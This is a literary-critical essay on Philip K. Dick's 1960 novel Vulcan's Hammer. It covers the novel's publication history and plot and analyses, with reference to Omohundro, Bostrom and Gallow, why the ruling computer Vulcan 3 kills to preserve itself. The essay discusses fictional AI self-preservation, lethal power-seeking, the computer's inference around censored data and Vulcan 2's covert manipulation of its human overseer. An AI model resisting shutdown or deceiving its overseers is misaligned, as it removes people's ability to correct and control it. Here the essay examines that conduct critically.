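# Philip K. Dick's Vulcan's Hammer: a world-governing computer that defends itself

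## How the book came to be written, and what happens in it

*Vulcan's Hammer* is a short science fiction novel by the American writer Philip K. Dick, published by Ace Books in September 1960. It is set in 2029, when the world's nations have handed their highest decisions to a computer called Vulcan 3. The story follows the officials who serve the computer and the rebels who want to smash it. People interested in artificial intelligence mention the book because the computer builds flying weapons and begins to kill once it detects a threat to itself.

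### From magazine novella to Ace Double

Dick wrote the story twice. The first version, a novella of 22,800 words, reached his agents at the Scott Meredith Literary Agency on 16 April of either 1953 or 1954. Paul Williams, who compiled a chronology of Dick's work, gave 1953 as the possible year, and the biographer Gregg Rickman listed 1954 as an alternative. The Dick scholar Frank Hollander argued for 1953 in a letter to the fanzine Simulacrum Meltdown (2001). Dick was sending off many stories in the spring of 1953. "Survey Team" arrived on 3 April and "Prominent Author" on 20 April, and he could easily have sent a longer piece between them. By April 1954 he had finished the novel *Solar Lottery* and was working mostly on novels. This evidence is circumstantial, but there seems to be no better argument for either year. In either case Dick wrote the novella before 1955, when John McCarthy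 and three colleagues used the phrase "artificial intelligence" in their proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The magazine *Future Science Fiction* printed the story in its issue 29 in 1956, the year the workshop met.

Four years later, at the start of January 1960, Scott Meredith forwarded a letter in which Donald Wollheim, the editor at Ace Books, proposed that Dick expand "Vulcan's Hammer" to 40,000 words. Wollheim had already suggested that he expand another magazine story, "Time Pawn", which became the novel *Dr. Futurity*, and had then complained about the result. Dick had by then lost much of his interest in science fiction, but Wollheim would buy it from him. According to Fantasy Literature's *Vulcan's Hammer by Philip K. Dick*, which draws on Lawrence Sutin's biography *Divine Invasions*, Dick had written nine mainstream novels by 1959 and sold none, and he had a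 wife to support and a first child on the way.

Dick answered Meredith on 4 January with a long and wary letter. He called the novella "a botched job, in the printed version", added that he had botched it himself, and ranked it among his worst efforts. But he thought parts of it were good, "even superb", and that the real body of good ideas was in about the first third. He called the ending "terrible". He had spent three days studying the story and making notes, and he enclosed a page and a half of ideas for Meredith to pass on.

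Much of the letter is about money. Wollheim wanted the expansion on speculation, so Dick would have to write it before knowing whether Ace would pay for it. No magazine would take the longer version, so if Ace refused it, Dick could not sell it elsewhere. "This gives Don all the cards", he wrote. He asked to submit a rough draft first so that Wollheim could object early. He also wondered whether he would do better to write a new science fiction novel, which other publishers might buy if Ace did not. He worried that the job would distract him from what he called his real work, a mainstream novel under contract, and said that the "Time Pawn" rewrite had almost killed him.

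He did the work in March and April 1960, faster than the several months he had predicted. Ace published the novel that September in an Ace Double, a cheap paperback with two short novels bound back to back, each with its own front cover. The other novel was *The Skynappers* by the British writer John Brunner. The volume cost 35 cents, and Dick's half was 139 pages long.

The broad changes Dick made in turning the novella into a novel are clearer than the detailed ones. He had told Meredith that he would build up the strong parts and reduce the weak ones without adding new ideas, whereas he had brought new ideas into "Time Pawn". The novel's plot largely follows the novella's, but the novel is much longer. Hollander, in Simulacrum Meltdown, counted about 60 paperback pages for the original and 135 for the Ace text. The basic situation was therefore already in print in 1956, with a computer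 in control of the government and a struggle when people try to take it back.

The book has stayed in circulation despite Dick's low opinion of the material. The bibliography *Vulcan's Hammer* lists an Italian translation in 1963, a German one in 1965, a British paperback in 1976 and American reissues as late as 2020. In November 2021 the director Francis Lawrence and the company New Republic Pictures announced a film version.

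### The world of 2029 and the people in it

In the novel's history, an atomic war ends in 1992. The following year the seventy surviving nations, afraid that another war would destroy mankind, sign an agreement at Lisbon that gives computers absolute power over top-level policy. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States built the computers. A schoolteacher in the story dates Vulcan 1 to 1970 and Vulcan 2 to 1975, and says Vulcan 3 was made during the war. The name comes from the machine's glowing red power lines, which reminded its creator of the Roman god Vulcan's forge.

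A world government called Unity carries out the computer's policy. A regional Director runs each of its eleven divisions (the count comes from *Artificial Intelligence* in the world Dick made, a reader's notes on Dick's fiction). The Managing Director, Jason Dill, ranks above them and works in Geneva. He answers only to Vulcan 3 and is the only person allowed to approach it. The Directors also rank above a large class of office workers, the T-class, recognisable in the street by their grey suits, white shirts and briefcases. Unity also runs the schools, and it sends dissenters to psychological laboratories, where achieving what officials call "sanity" usually takes about a week.

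The opposition is the Healers, a mass movement only two years old when the story begins. Its leaders wear monks' robes and take the title "Father". Officials tell the public that the Healers want to wreck civilisation, but among themselves they say only that the movement wants to destroy Vulcan 3.

The central character is William Barris, the North American Director, a conscientious man who has devoted his life to his work and believes in Unity on principle. He suspects his colleague Taubmann of caring mainly about his own status. Taubmann is the South American Director, although his region includes Alabama and Atlanta. Father Fields, a founder of the Healers, is a fifty-nine-year-old electrician who was one of the best turret-wiring experts of the war. He spent two months in the Atlanta laboratory, where he delayed treatment by being ill, and then escaped through the wall with a device he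 made from an air-conditioning unit, using a spoon and a toothpick. Marion Fields is his nine-year-old daughter. Rachel Pitt is the widow of the man who dies in the first chapter.

Dick tells the story mainly through Barris and Dill, and much less often through Marion. He never shows as much of Father Fields's thoughts, which helps hide the most important fact about the Healers until late in the book.

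### The plot

Most of the opening chapter appears on the bookseller Biblio's page for *Vulcan's Hammer*. Arthur Pitt, a minor Unity official, comes out of an office in Cedar Groves, Alabama, and finds fifty or sixty townspeople closing in on his car. They are mechanics, clerks, farmers and housewives, with a grocer still in his apron. A man in a brown robe stands quietly on the kerb. Pitt calls Taubmann, who tells him that help is coming and keeps asking for a clear picture of the Healer to give to Vulcan 3. When Pitt raises his scanner, rocks hit the car. The crowd stalls the engine by some electrical means and cuts through the roof with a heat drill. Pitt burns his briefcase and papers with a pocket weapon before the crowd drags him down and kills him.

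A second camera, disguised as a cigar lighter, has been recording all this. Pitt's superiors had put it in his car without his knowledge. Someone in the crowd reaches out, finds the right cable and pulls it. So the reader learns within a few pages that Unity spies on its own staff and that somebody in the mob understands the equipment.

Barris examines the scrap of tape with Taubmann and wonders whether the robed man is Father Fields. Taubmann tells him to ask Vulcan 3, since "that's what it's for". Barris points out that the computer has made no statement in over fifteen months. After Taubmann leaves, Barris starts to call the Atlanta laboratory to check on Taubmann, but hangs up. He decides he cannot trust his motives, because Dill is getting old, one of the Directors will succeed him, and accusing Taubmann of treason would help Barris's own chances. He calls Geneva instead and asks to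 put an emergency request to Vulcan 3. An official tells him that there is a three-day delay, even for Directors, and that Dill is in conference. His earlier question about the Healers has also gone unanswered for a long time. Barris begins to suspect that Dill is cutting the other Directors off from the computer, or that Vulcan 3 has replied and Dill is withholding the reply. He also writes to Rachel Pitt about her husband's death, and finds that he cannot stay silent about so many deaths, as Vulcan 3 has.

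Meanwhile, Dill visits a school where the children are learning the history of the Vulcan computers. Marion Fields asks him if he isn't ashamed to "let a machine tell you what to do". Her teacher, Agnes Parker, freezes and expects to lose her job or have to request therapy.

Dill still secretly consults Vulcan 2, the older computer, which Unity has retired from governing. On its advice, he has been keeping all information about the Healers from Vulcan 3. As he leaves one of these visits, the only light in the corridor goes out, and he hears a dry rustling and sees a pair of shining eyes. He thinks a bat or a bird has come down in the lift, but it is one of the machines that give the novel its title. Vulcan 3 has been building them, at first as "mobile data-collecting units" and later as weapons. By Dill's next visit to Vulcan 3, it has worked out on its own that a popular movement must exist.

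The novel describes these machines as flying, rustling and moving in swarms, and Barris compares them to wasps. Some plot summaries wrongly call them killer androids. The publishers' blurbs also describe them as flying. The back cover of the 1976 British edition, reproduced in the gallery *Vulcan's Hammer*, promises "winged terror", and the description on FictionDB's *Vulcan's Hammer* page has gleaming machines that soar through the air and strike down Vulcan 3's friends as well as its foes.

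For a while the two men investigate each other. Barris thinks Dill may be betraying Unity. Dill, according to the summaries, has received a letter accusing Barris of contact with the Healers, and he searches Barris's file but finds only a life of routine and work. Then somebody or something wrecks Vulcan 2, in what looks at first like a terrorist attack. Barris has a crew crate the remains by eight the next morning, and at nine a transport leaves with them for New York, where he hopes to have the machine repaired.

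The attack brings Barris and Dill together, since each now has reason to believe that the other is not the enemy. Barris also learns of Vulcan 2's assessment of its successor, which includes the remark that Vulcan 3 "is in essence alive". He concludes that they must assume the worst, that Vulcan 3 has filled the gap Dill left in its information and knows who its opponents are. One of the flying machines has tried to kill Father Fields and one has killed Agnes Parker. Barris infers that one or more also destroyed Vulcan 2, and nothing in the story offers a better explanation. He also sees that the machines do not hate anybody. To Vulcan 3, he says, "we are objects, not people", and the machines kill those who happen to be in the way.

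The crisis comes at an extraordinary meeting of the Directors in Geneva. The order of events in this part of the story is taken from summaries. The Directors indict Dill for treason because he withheld data about the Healers from Vulcan 3. The charge is true, which makes his position very weak. Barris tells him that they will have to fight, because "Vulcan 3 is taking over". The meeting breaks up in violence, and Dill dies in it. Some Directors stay loyal to the computer and others turn against it, and some of those who turn against it join the Healers. Barris, no longer a Director and now a traitor to the loyal side, escapes to New York.

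There he finds Father Fields, and they plan to attack the fortress in Geneva, where Vulcan 3 lies at the deepest level, with three fast military cruisers and a hundred picked men. Success depends on the first ten minutes inside, because they do not expect a second chance. As the cruisers approach, hammers swarm out to meet them, so fast that they vanish and reappear as "slender needles". The rebels, the loyal part of Unity and the machines fight a three-sided battle, which Fantasy Literature found rushed. Barris reaches the computer with a bomb and destroys it.

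The victory is less simple than it looks, because a computer had created the Healers. Vulcan 2 had foreseen that its replacement, Vulcan 3, would become aware of itself and turn on human beings, and it devised the movement to destroy Vulcan 3. Vulcan 2 had also advised Dill to keep Vulcan 3 from hearing of the rebels, so the head of Unity had been protecting the movement without knowing who was behind it. In a passage that James Burton quotes in *The Philosophy of Science Fiction* (2015), Father Fields takes no comfort from having won. "We were pawns of those two things", he says, and he complains that the computers had come to life while living people had turned into things.

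Accounts of the settlement after the war differ slightly. In one common summary, humanity is freed from Unity as well as from the computer. This would give the Healers everything they had wanted, since they regarded Unity as an extension of the machine with people as its parts. Other summaries mention only the destruction of Vulcan 3 and the return of decisions to human hands. Burton's *The Philosophy of Science Fiction* emphasizes Fields's discovery rather than any new constitution. The claim that Unity itself ends therefore rests on summaries, and it is a little hard to reconcile with the fact that some of Unity's own Directors helped the Healers win the war.

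## How the computer gets its power and its information

At the end of the novel, people take back the decision-making power that their governments signed away thirty-six years earlier. Dick tells much of this history when Dill visits the school.

### The Lisbon agreement and a child's objection to it

Governments had used computers for years, but at first only "in a purely advisory capacity". Hundreds of trained experts built the machines. Governments could ignore the answers, so a wrong one could cause a disaster only if someone decided to act on it. After the atomic war, the Lisbon agreement made the computers' answers binding. By 2029 the law names a single machine, Vulcan 3, which determines all policy.

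Dill explains that nations would stop fighting only if they submitted to an authority above all of them. In a passage that *The World Dick Made* quotes, he says they had to do this realistically, "not in the idealistic manner of the UN days". But a world council would consist of people, and Dill asks how anyone could be sure its members would be free of the hatred and bias that had divided people for centuries. He argues that a machine does not suffer from "the poisoning bias of self-interest and feeling", so it can make the objective calculations that human beings manage only in theory. His case for giving the computer power depends less on its intelligence than on its supposed lack of self-interest.

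Vulcan 3 turns out to want at least its own survival, but the argument would have a weakness even if it didn't. A decision depends on the evidence as well as on the judge. The Lisbon agreement makes the computer the judge, but people still collect the evidence, choose what to send on and pass back the answers. They are as self-interested as before. When Barris doubts his own motives for suspecting Taubmann, he admits to himself that he is not disinterested and that "none of us are, in the whole Unity structure".

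Marion Fields objects on different grounds when she asks Dill whether he is ashamed to take orders from a machine. Her question concerns what people lose when they stop deciding things for themselves, not whether Vulcan 3 makes mistakes or has favourites. It would still be a good question if every policy the computer chose were wise. Dill's reasoning does not answer it, since it shows at most that the computer will decide fairly. Marion also says in class that the Lisbon laws dethroned God. The notes at "the world Dick made" treat this as a hint of religious allegory, with Dill as the high priest, the only person allowed to talk to the deity.

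A defender of the agreement could reply that peace is worth some loss of pride. By Fantasy Literature's account, all had gone well for more than thirty years, and Marion, at nine, has never lived through a world war. But her question frightens Agnes Parker, which makes this defence harder to accept. Dick writes that the schools' task is to give the young "the proper attitudes". If people had accepted an impartial judge because the case for it was good, their teachers would have little reason to be so frightened of a child who doubted it.

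### How a question reaches Vulcan 3

Even a Director cannot question the computer at will. In the chapter reprinted by Biblio, Barris's call to Geneva has to pass through a series of desks before he reaches an official, who leaves the screen blank so that Barris hears only a voice. The official asks whether he has any "first-order data", since new evidence can apparently earn an emergency hearing. Everything Barris has is already on file, so he must submit his request in the usual way and wait three days.

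Directors usually submit a question by filling in a form and sending it to Dill, who puts the question to Vulcan 3. People feed information to the computers on punch cards, a detail that Fantasy Literature finds dated. Vulcan 3 answers in a ribbon of shining letters that appear for a moment and vanish, so Dill has to read quickly. Nobody else may approach the machine, so the other Directors know only what Dill reports and can't check it against the original text.

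A queue keeps trivial questions away from the computer, and a closed door protects it from saboteurs and from officials who want to plead their own case. But together these rules let Dill choose which questions go in, which facts go with them and which answers come out, powers that are not mentioned in the Lisbon agreement. He can keep a subject from ever coming up, though he cannot tell Vulcan 3 what to decide. He is responsible only to Vulcan 3, and he can withhold from it the information it would need to discipline him.

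Barris therefore cannot tell why Vulcan 3 has issued no statement for fifteen months. Taubmann suggests, not very seriously, that it may not know what to say. Either of Barris's suspicions about Dill would explain the silence, and so would a fault in the machine. Barris could find out only by asking Vulcan 3, and his question would have to go through Dill.

In the case of the Healers, the explanation is Dill's secret censorship. He could not pass on a question about them without revealing to the computer that they existed, so he presumably withheld Barris's inquiry. He must also have withheld much of the evidence that Unity's staff collect in the field. If Arthur Pitt had got a perfect picture of the robed man before being killed by the mob, Dill would have had to keep it from the computer it was meant for.

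### What Dill leaves out and what Vulcan 3 works out

Dill keeps information about the Healers from Vulcan 3 because he fears it would order mass executions. Unity would be legally bound to carry them out, since the agreement gives the computer absolute power.

Vulcan 2 advised him to do this, and his dealings with it are a return to the system from before the treaty. He puts his questions on punch cards, waits up to a day for a reply, and is free to ignore it. Vulcan 2 has no legal authority, but it steers him very effectively because he does not know that it founded the movement he is hiding. Taking away the computers' formal power would not have been enough to make them safe, because an official who secretly depends on one source of advice is easy to lead.

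The plan fails because Vulcan 3 can infer what it has not been told. It deduces "from general historic principles" which social conflicts must be developing. Dick gives enough of the argument to reconstruct it. People with little property care more about gain than about security, and see society as "an arena of adventure" in which they might rise. A long period of stability gives them security but few chances of gain. They will therefore grow dissatisfied and form a movement. Vulcan 3's data contain no such movement, so either the principle has failed or somebody has left the movement out.

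Dill sweats as he reads this. He feels that he is dealing with a mind greater than that of any man or group of men. He takes this as proof of an idea Dick credits to a character named Greenstreet, that a machine could do more than repeat human work faster. Dill had removed facts without replacing them. That works on a reader with no expectations, but one who knows roughly what a society like Unity's should contain can learn from what is missing. To hide the Healers properly, Dill would have had to invent a false picture of the world and keep it consistent from card to card.

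The deduction is quite accurate about the movement's membership. Pitt, looking at the mob, thinks "The usual-lower middle-class, always the same", and these are much the people whom Vulcan 3 expects to rebel. But Vulcan 3 cannot work out a name, a face or an address from general principles, and they give it no reason to suspect that another computer founded the movement. Reviews from My Couch's *PKD predates ‘Terminator’ with ‘Vulcan’s Hammer’ (1960)* points out that Vulcan 2, Vulcan 3 and Dill all act on incomplete information, and that each knows somebody is withholding something but misunderstands what this means. The reviewer sees the same idea at the centre of Dick's short story "The Minority Report". In *Vulcan's Hammer*, it explains much of the plot, including the time Barris and Dill waste investigating each other.

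Vulcan 3 needs specific information, but only Dill could supply it, and the computer has reason to distrust him. The hammers, which it builds at first only to collect data, let it observe the world without asking him. Because a rule keeps everyone else away from the computer, hardly anybody can notice what it is making. Dill encounters a hammer, which he mistakes for a bat, just after visiting Vulcan 2, so Vulcan 3 may have learned of his secret consultations quite early.

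Dill's censorship was Unity's only check on Vulcan 3, and for a while it worked as he wanted, because the computer could not order the execution of people it had no information about. But it also left Unity without a policy on the Healers, since the only authority that could make one had not officially been told about them. Meanwhile, officials like Pitt were dying. Because the censorship was illegal, Dill could not explain it to the other Directors or ask them whether he was right. It looked like treason to them, and they eventually accused him of it.

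Withholding data also gave Vulcan 3 a reason to build machines that could gather it. It is hard to say how far Dill is to blame for this. Vulcan 2 believed the danger lay in Vulcan 3's nature, in which case a well-informed Vulcan 3 might have built the hammers anyway. But the machines began as a remedy for missing data, which counts against Dill. If Dill was right that Vulcan 3 would order the Healers executed, however, honesty would have been no safer, because Unity's police would have carried out the order without any need for hammers. The treaty had removed every lawful way to refuse, so Dill had no good choice left.

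### Vulcan 3 as the inspector of a panopticon

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed the panopticon as a circular prison where an inspector at the centre could see into every cell without being seen. Since the prisoners never knew when he was looking, they had to behave all the time. One academic reading of *Vulcan's Hammer* compares Vulcan 3 to this inspector. It applies five features that Harry Strub used in 1989 to compare Bentham's prison with George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*: inspection from a central position, certain punishment, covert observation, an invisible presence everywhere and a hierarchy of watchers.

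Much in the novel fits Bentham's idea. The hammers are covert, and Dick describes them as "beyond the range of visibility". Schools train children to approve of the computer, and psychological laboratories correct adults who do not. Rank depends on closeness to Vulcan 3, with Dill at the top, the Directors below him, and most people, who don't even have request forms, at the bottom. Barris feels a deep dread whenever he visits the Atlanta laboratory, although his position gives him complete immunity. When he telephones Geneva to ask whether Vulcan 3 is working out chess openings, he is careful to sound as if he is joking, because "his scalp depended on it". Nobody has threatened him, but he polices his own voice in case the wrong person is listening, which is very close to the effect Bentham wanted.

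For much of the story, though, Vulcan 3 can see very little. The Healers have existed for two years and can organise an entire town, block its roads and jam its vidphones. A grocer in Alabama knows about them, and Taubmann mentions that commercial news analysts discuss their aims. Vulcan 3 still has to deduce their existence from the principles of history.

The best evidence for an all-knowing Vulcan 3 comes from Barris, who says that it has been able "to complete the picture" and had known that Father Fields was its enemy. But he introduces this as "the most pessimistic premise", which they must assume to plan safely. He is probably right, since the hammers have been at work for some time by then. But his remark is poor evidence about the months before, when Vulcan 3 lacked so much information that a mass movement could stay hidden from it.

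The hammers are also too secret to make people careful. Bentham's prisoners behave because they know about the inspector, even though they cannot tell when he is watching, but almost nobody knows that the hammers exist. The hidden scanner in Pitt's car had the same problem, and could only record what happened to him.

Humans do most of the watching that frightens people. Pitt's superiors fitted the scanner, Taubmann's staff run the Atlanta laboratory, and Agnes Parker is afraid of what Unity will do to her. Vulcan 3 may be legally responsible for all this, since it decides policy, but it does not carry out the surveillance. Its servants are not very good at it either. After Father Fields escaped from Atlanta, Unity heard nothing more of him until the scanner in Pitt's car caught a blurred figure who might have been him. Barris complains that the police are "always a few minutes late".

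The comparison with Bentham therefore best fits the later part of the novel, when Vulcan 3 has its own means of observation and no longer depends on Dill. Earlier, the computer is more like a prisoner, kept in a closed room deep under Geneva with one permitted visitor, who decides what it may know.

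## Why the computer fights for its survival

The novel explains the killing in an assessment left behind by Vulcan 2, which expected its successor to become dangerous. On pages 97 and 98 of the 1960 edition, Vulcan 2 reports "the appearance of cognitive faculties operating on a value level" in Vulcan 3 and takes this as a sign of a personality growing beyond strict logic. It writes that Vulcan 3 differs essentially in its "manipulation of nonrational values of an ultimate kind", and concludes that the newer machine is in essence alive.

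A purely logical machine can work out how to reach an aim, but somebody has to give it the aim. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it wants only as means. Values "of an ultimate kind" sound like final goals. Vulcan 2 seems to be reporting that Vulcan 3 has begun to deal with ends as well as means. If so, Vulcan 3 may no longer want only what its builders wanted. About a dozen pages later, Dick adds that Vulcan 2 had deduced that Vulcan 3 would, as a result, show "inclinations similar enough to the survival drive of living organisms".

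Vulcan 2 is a biased witness, though. Vulcan 3 had replaced it, and Vulcan 2 had founded the Healers to destroy Vulcan 3. It also helped to bring about the behaviour it predicted. By the time Vulcan 3 made weapons, the Healers were a mass movement whose whole purpose was to smash it, so readers never learn how it would have behaved without that threat.

### How the hammers became weapons

Vulcan 3 built the first hammers to collect the data that Dill was withholding. The critic Laurence Rickels (2010) describes the later ones as "rewired as weapons", so hammers could now kill enemies as well as locate them.

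Barris believes Vulcan 3 identified Vulcan 2 as an enemy shortly before it identified Father Fields as one. Destroying the old computer ended the secret advice that had kept Vulcan 3 ignorant of the rebels. The attempt on Fields is easier to explain, because he led the people who wanted to break into the fortress.

The murder of Agnes Parker is harder to explain. The computer may have been searching for Father Fields, whose outspoken daughter was Parker's pupil, and killed Parker because she was in the way. One academic reading is that the computer was punishing her for failing to keep her pupils obedient. That is possible, but a nervous teacher with one outspoken pupil is a very small threat to a world government.

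More and more Unity members then die as the mysterious flying weapons, the hammers, begin to appear, according to Fantasy Literature. A hammer also injures Barris. The hammers are not responsible for every official's death, since a human mob killed Arthur Pitt.

Barris says the machines kill whoever is in the way, "because we are there" and not because they have orders. This is a little hard to reconcile with his belief that Vulcan 3 knew exactly who its enemies were, since something must have picked out Fields and Vulcan 2. He probably means only that Vulcan 3 selects its targets coldly. If people are objects to it, they can be useful or get in its way, but it has no obligations to them.

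### Instinct and the hunger for power

If Vulcan 3 has an instinct for survival, as Vulcan 2's assessment suggests, its behaviour needs little further explanation. Animals defend themselves without first working out what their lives are good for, and Barris's comparison with wasps suggests something similar. But it is unclear how a computer would get such an instinct. Animals have one because ancestors that neglected their safety left fewer descendants, whereas engineers built Vulcan 3 during a war to make calculations.

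*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the same contrast between aliens and machines. An intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things at all. Dick is free to decide that his computer has come to life, but calling it alive does not explain how the change happened. Vulcan 2's phrase, "similar enough to" a survival drive, is also cautious and implies only a resemblance in behaviour.

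The academic reading mentioned above attributes the takeover to a desire for power instead. It borrows from George Orwell, who called the hunger for power "a natural instinct that does not need to be explained". Barris's warning that Vulcan 3 "is taking over" gives this reading some support. But Orwell was writing about human beings, and he thought the hunger was dominant in comparatively few of them. If it needs no explanation in people, that is because they are used to seeing it in one another, which is no reason to expect it in a computer.

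Bostrom quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's warning against assuming that nonhuman minds have human motives. The covers of old pulp magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and apparently never considered whether a giant insect would. A fictional computer's lust for power may likewise come from its human author.

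The plot also fits this explanation badly. Vulcan 3 has had absolute authority over high-level policy since before the story begins. It lacks reliable information and protection from people who want to blow it up, and most of its known violence is directed at these two problems. It does gain power by building the hammers, because it no longer needs Unity's police to act for it. But it could want that power as a means, without enjoying ruling anybody. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* describes the general idea that a wide variety of agents will find power helpful for their goals and will therefore pursue it.

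### Staying in operation in order to keep order

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the researcher Stephen Omohundro (2007) offered an explanation of self-protection in machines that requires neither instinct nor ambition. He argued that AI systems with harmless goals are not necessarily harmless. He wrote that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is to prevent others from harming the system.

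Omohundro's usual example is a chess-playing robot. It cannot play chess while it is switched off, so if its goal is to play good chess, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily and explained it to his friends, while some adults at Omohundro's lectures stood up, red in the face, to object.

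Bostrom turned the argument into his instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation first. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve that goal by continuing to exist. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He points out that people fill in their tax returns for instrumental reasons, but nobody says they have a drive to do so.

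Vulcan 3's job is to keep the world in order, and it cannot do that if someone destroys it. Omohundro's argument implies that a machine acquires something very close to self-interest as soon as it has a lasting job, although Dill tells the schoolchildren that a machine has no self-interest.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the reasoning would go. Suppose that Vulcan 3 cares only about whether order holds for the next ten years. It puts the probability at 0.95 if it keeps running and at 0.60 if the Healers destroy it. Its destruction would therefore lower the chance of order by 0.35. Suppose also that if it fights back, it has an even chance of surviving. The probability of order if it fights is then

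0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775,

compared with 0.60 if it does nothing. Its mandate alone gives it a reason to fight.

But fighting may itself cause disorder. If it lowers the probability of order by some amount *d*, whoever wins, then Vulcan 3 should fight only if *d* is less than 0.775 − 0.60, or 0.175. Secretly murdering a schoolteacher barely lowers the probability. A war that splits the government could easily lower it by more than 0.175, and a machine that cared only about order should then let the Healers smash it.

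The example also shows fairly exactly what Barris's remark about objects means. A person matters to the computer only by making order more or less likely, so Agnes Parker's death matters only if it causes unrest. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states often seek power without obliterating their competitors, because a state may give at least a modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. A similar concern might have saved Parker. But Dill argued for trusting a computer because it would have no feelings to distort its judgement, and nobody seems to have asked whether some of those feelings were useful.

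Two other parts of the theory fit the plot. Omohundro expected almost all such systems to protect whatever they use to measure their own success. Dill's censorship interfered with Vulcan 3's measurements, since the computer could not tell how well order was holding while he hid a rebellion from it. Bostrom argues that even an agent whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would often have a reason "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system", and he adds in a footnote that humans might be such threats.

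The open war at the end is harder to explain if Vulcan 3 wanted only order, because it fought on while Unity fell apart. But it may not have foreseen the split among the Directors when it sent out the first armed hammers, and after the split there was little order left to lose. Dick does not reveal enough of its reasoning to show whether by then it was still doing its job or had started to value its own existence.

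### An objection from decision theory

In *Instrumental Divergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, April 2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that survival, technology and resources may well be useful to have, but that Bostrom is too quick to conclude from this that an agent would be rational to pursue them. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire, for example, but is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the probability of failure.

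Gallow examines the claim about pursuit with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, about whose desires nobody knows anything. Each way the world might turn out gets a number for how well it would satisfy her. The expected utility of an act is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if she performs the act:

EU(*A*) = Σ *D*(*W*) × *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*).

Here *D*(*W*) is the number for world *W*, and *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*W*) is the probability of that world given act *A*. Sia chooses the act with the highest total. Gallow then treats the numbers as random. They all have the same expected value, each is as likely to fall a given distance above that value as below it, and an observer who learns one number learns nothing about the rest.

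On these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either act in any single decision between two, because every set of desires that favours one has a mirror image that favours the other. If she can either resist being switched off or allow it, the chance that she will prefer to resist is one half.

Some of Bostrom's thesis survives this. Gallow finds that Sia will lean towards acts that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or allow her more choices later. But in one of Gallow's examples, the preference for more choices makes her more likely to risk death. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six risk of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. All else being equal, she is more likely to play, because playing may lead to many further choices. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental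 Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require preserving one's goals either.

Much of this is irrelevant to a computer with a known job. Gallow acknowledges that a system trained for a task may be likelier to want to do that task than anything else, but sets this aside. If Vulcan 3 wants lasting order and believes that order depends on it, its desires are not random and it is much more likely than not to resist. The length of the job matters too. In one of Gallow's examples, a machine that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and gather resources on the way. Vulcan 3's task has no end date, so it always has a reason to keep itself running.

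Gallow's point about the cost of pursuit does apply to Vulcan 3, and *d* in the example above represents that cost. The objection is also stronger if Vulcan 2's assessment is right. A Vulcan 3 that has acquired ultimate values of its own may no longer want order above everything else, in which case nobody can predict its actions from its mandate. It would probably still resist attempts to change those values, since Gallow finds this kind of resistance the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. But a reader who takes the word "alive" seriously has less reason to be sure that Vulcan 3 kills in order to do its job.

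### Why Vulcan 2 founded the Healers

Nobody in the novel offers Vulcan 3 a replacement that would do its work equally well, so the clearest test of its motives never occurs. Vulcan 2 did have a successor, Vulcan 3, and started a movement against it. Two common explanations are that Vulcan 2 wanted to protect people from Vulcan 3 or that it feared being replaced.

An agent that values its survival only as a means should be willing to give way to a successor with the same goal. Bostrom makes the related point that software able to copy itself or move between machines need not care much about any particular machine, as long as something with its goals carries on. In the earlier example, suppose the old computer would keep order with probability 0.95 and a new one with probability 0.97. If the old computer cares only about order, it should step aside. If it also values its own existence at more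 than 0.02 on the same scale, it should try to stay, even though the world would be governed slightly worse.

Vulcan 2 did not give way, but this doesn't prove that it valued its own existence. In its assessment, it describes a successor with different ultimate values. A machine devoted only to peace would have good reason to oppose such a successor, even if the machine were neither alive nor afraid.

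The dates also count against the usual explanation, that Vulcan 2 feared being superseded, at least in its simplest form. Unity's engineers, or their predecessors, built Vulcan 3 during the war, and according to Fantasy Literature's summary it has governed since 1993. The Healers are only two years old in 2029, so they could not have prevented a replacement that happened more than thirty years before they began. Vulcan 2 could still have feared losing its place as Dill's secret adviser, or being scrapped, but these fears are narrower than a general fear of being superseded.

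Vulcan 2's choice of allies fits the protective motive better. People who object to government by a machine would be unlikely to put an older machine back in charge. The plan also did not need Vulcan 2 to survive, since the Healers it founded destroyed Vulcan 3 after the hammers had wrecked Vulcan 2. Its advice to Dill is less useful evidence, because keeping the rebels secret protected them from mass execution but also protected the weapon Vulcan 2 was preparing.

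Vulcan 2 probably did want to protect people, though the evidence is thin and its methods were harsh. The movement it founded killed Arthur Pitt for doing his job. If Vulcan 2 was weighing the safety of mankind against the lives of a few officials, its reasoning was uncomfortably like that which would let Vulcan 3 kill a schoolteacher for the sake of order. Father Fields, who calls himself and his followers pawns of both computers, does not seem to think their different aims excuse either of them.

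## How the book has been judged, and how well it works as a parable

Like Father Fields, the first reviewers did not much enjoy the victory over Vulcan 3. *Book Reviews from the SF Press* includes an unsigned review from the February 1961 issue of *Amazing*. The reviewer liked the "shocker of an opening", which gives no real hint of who is good and who is bad, but could not get "too enthusiastic about any of the alternatives offered", which were the computer, the Directors and the Healers. The reviewer thought this choice weakened the ending and raised "grave doubts about the stability of the future".

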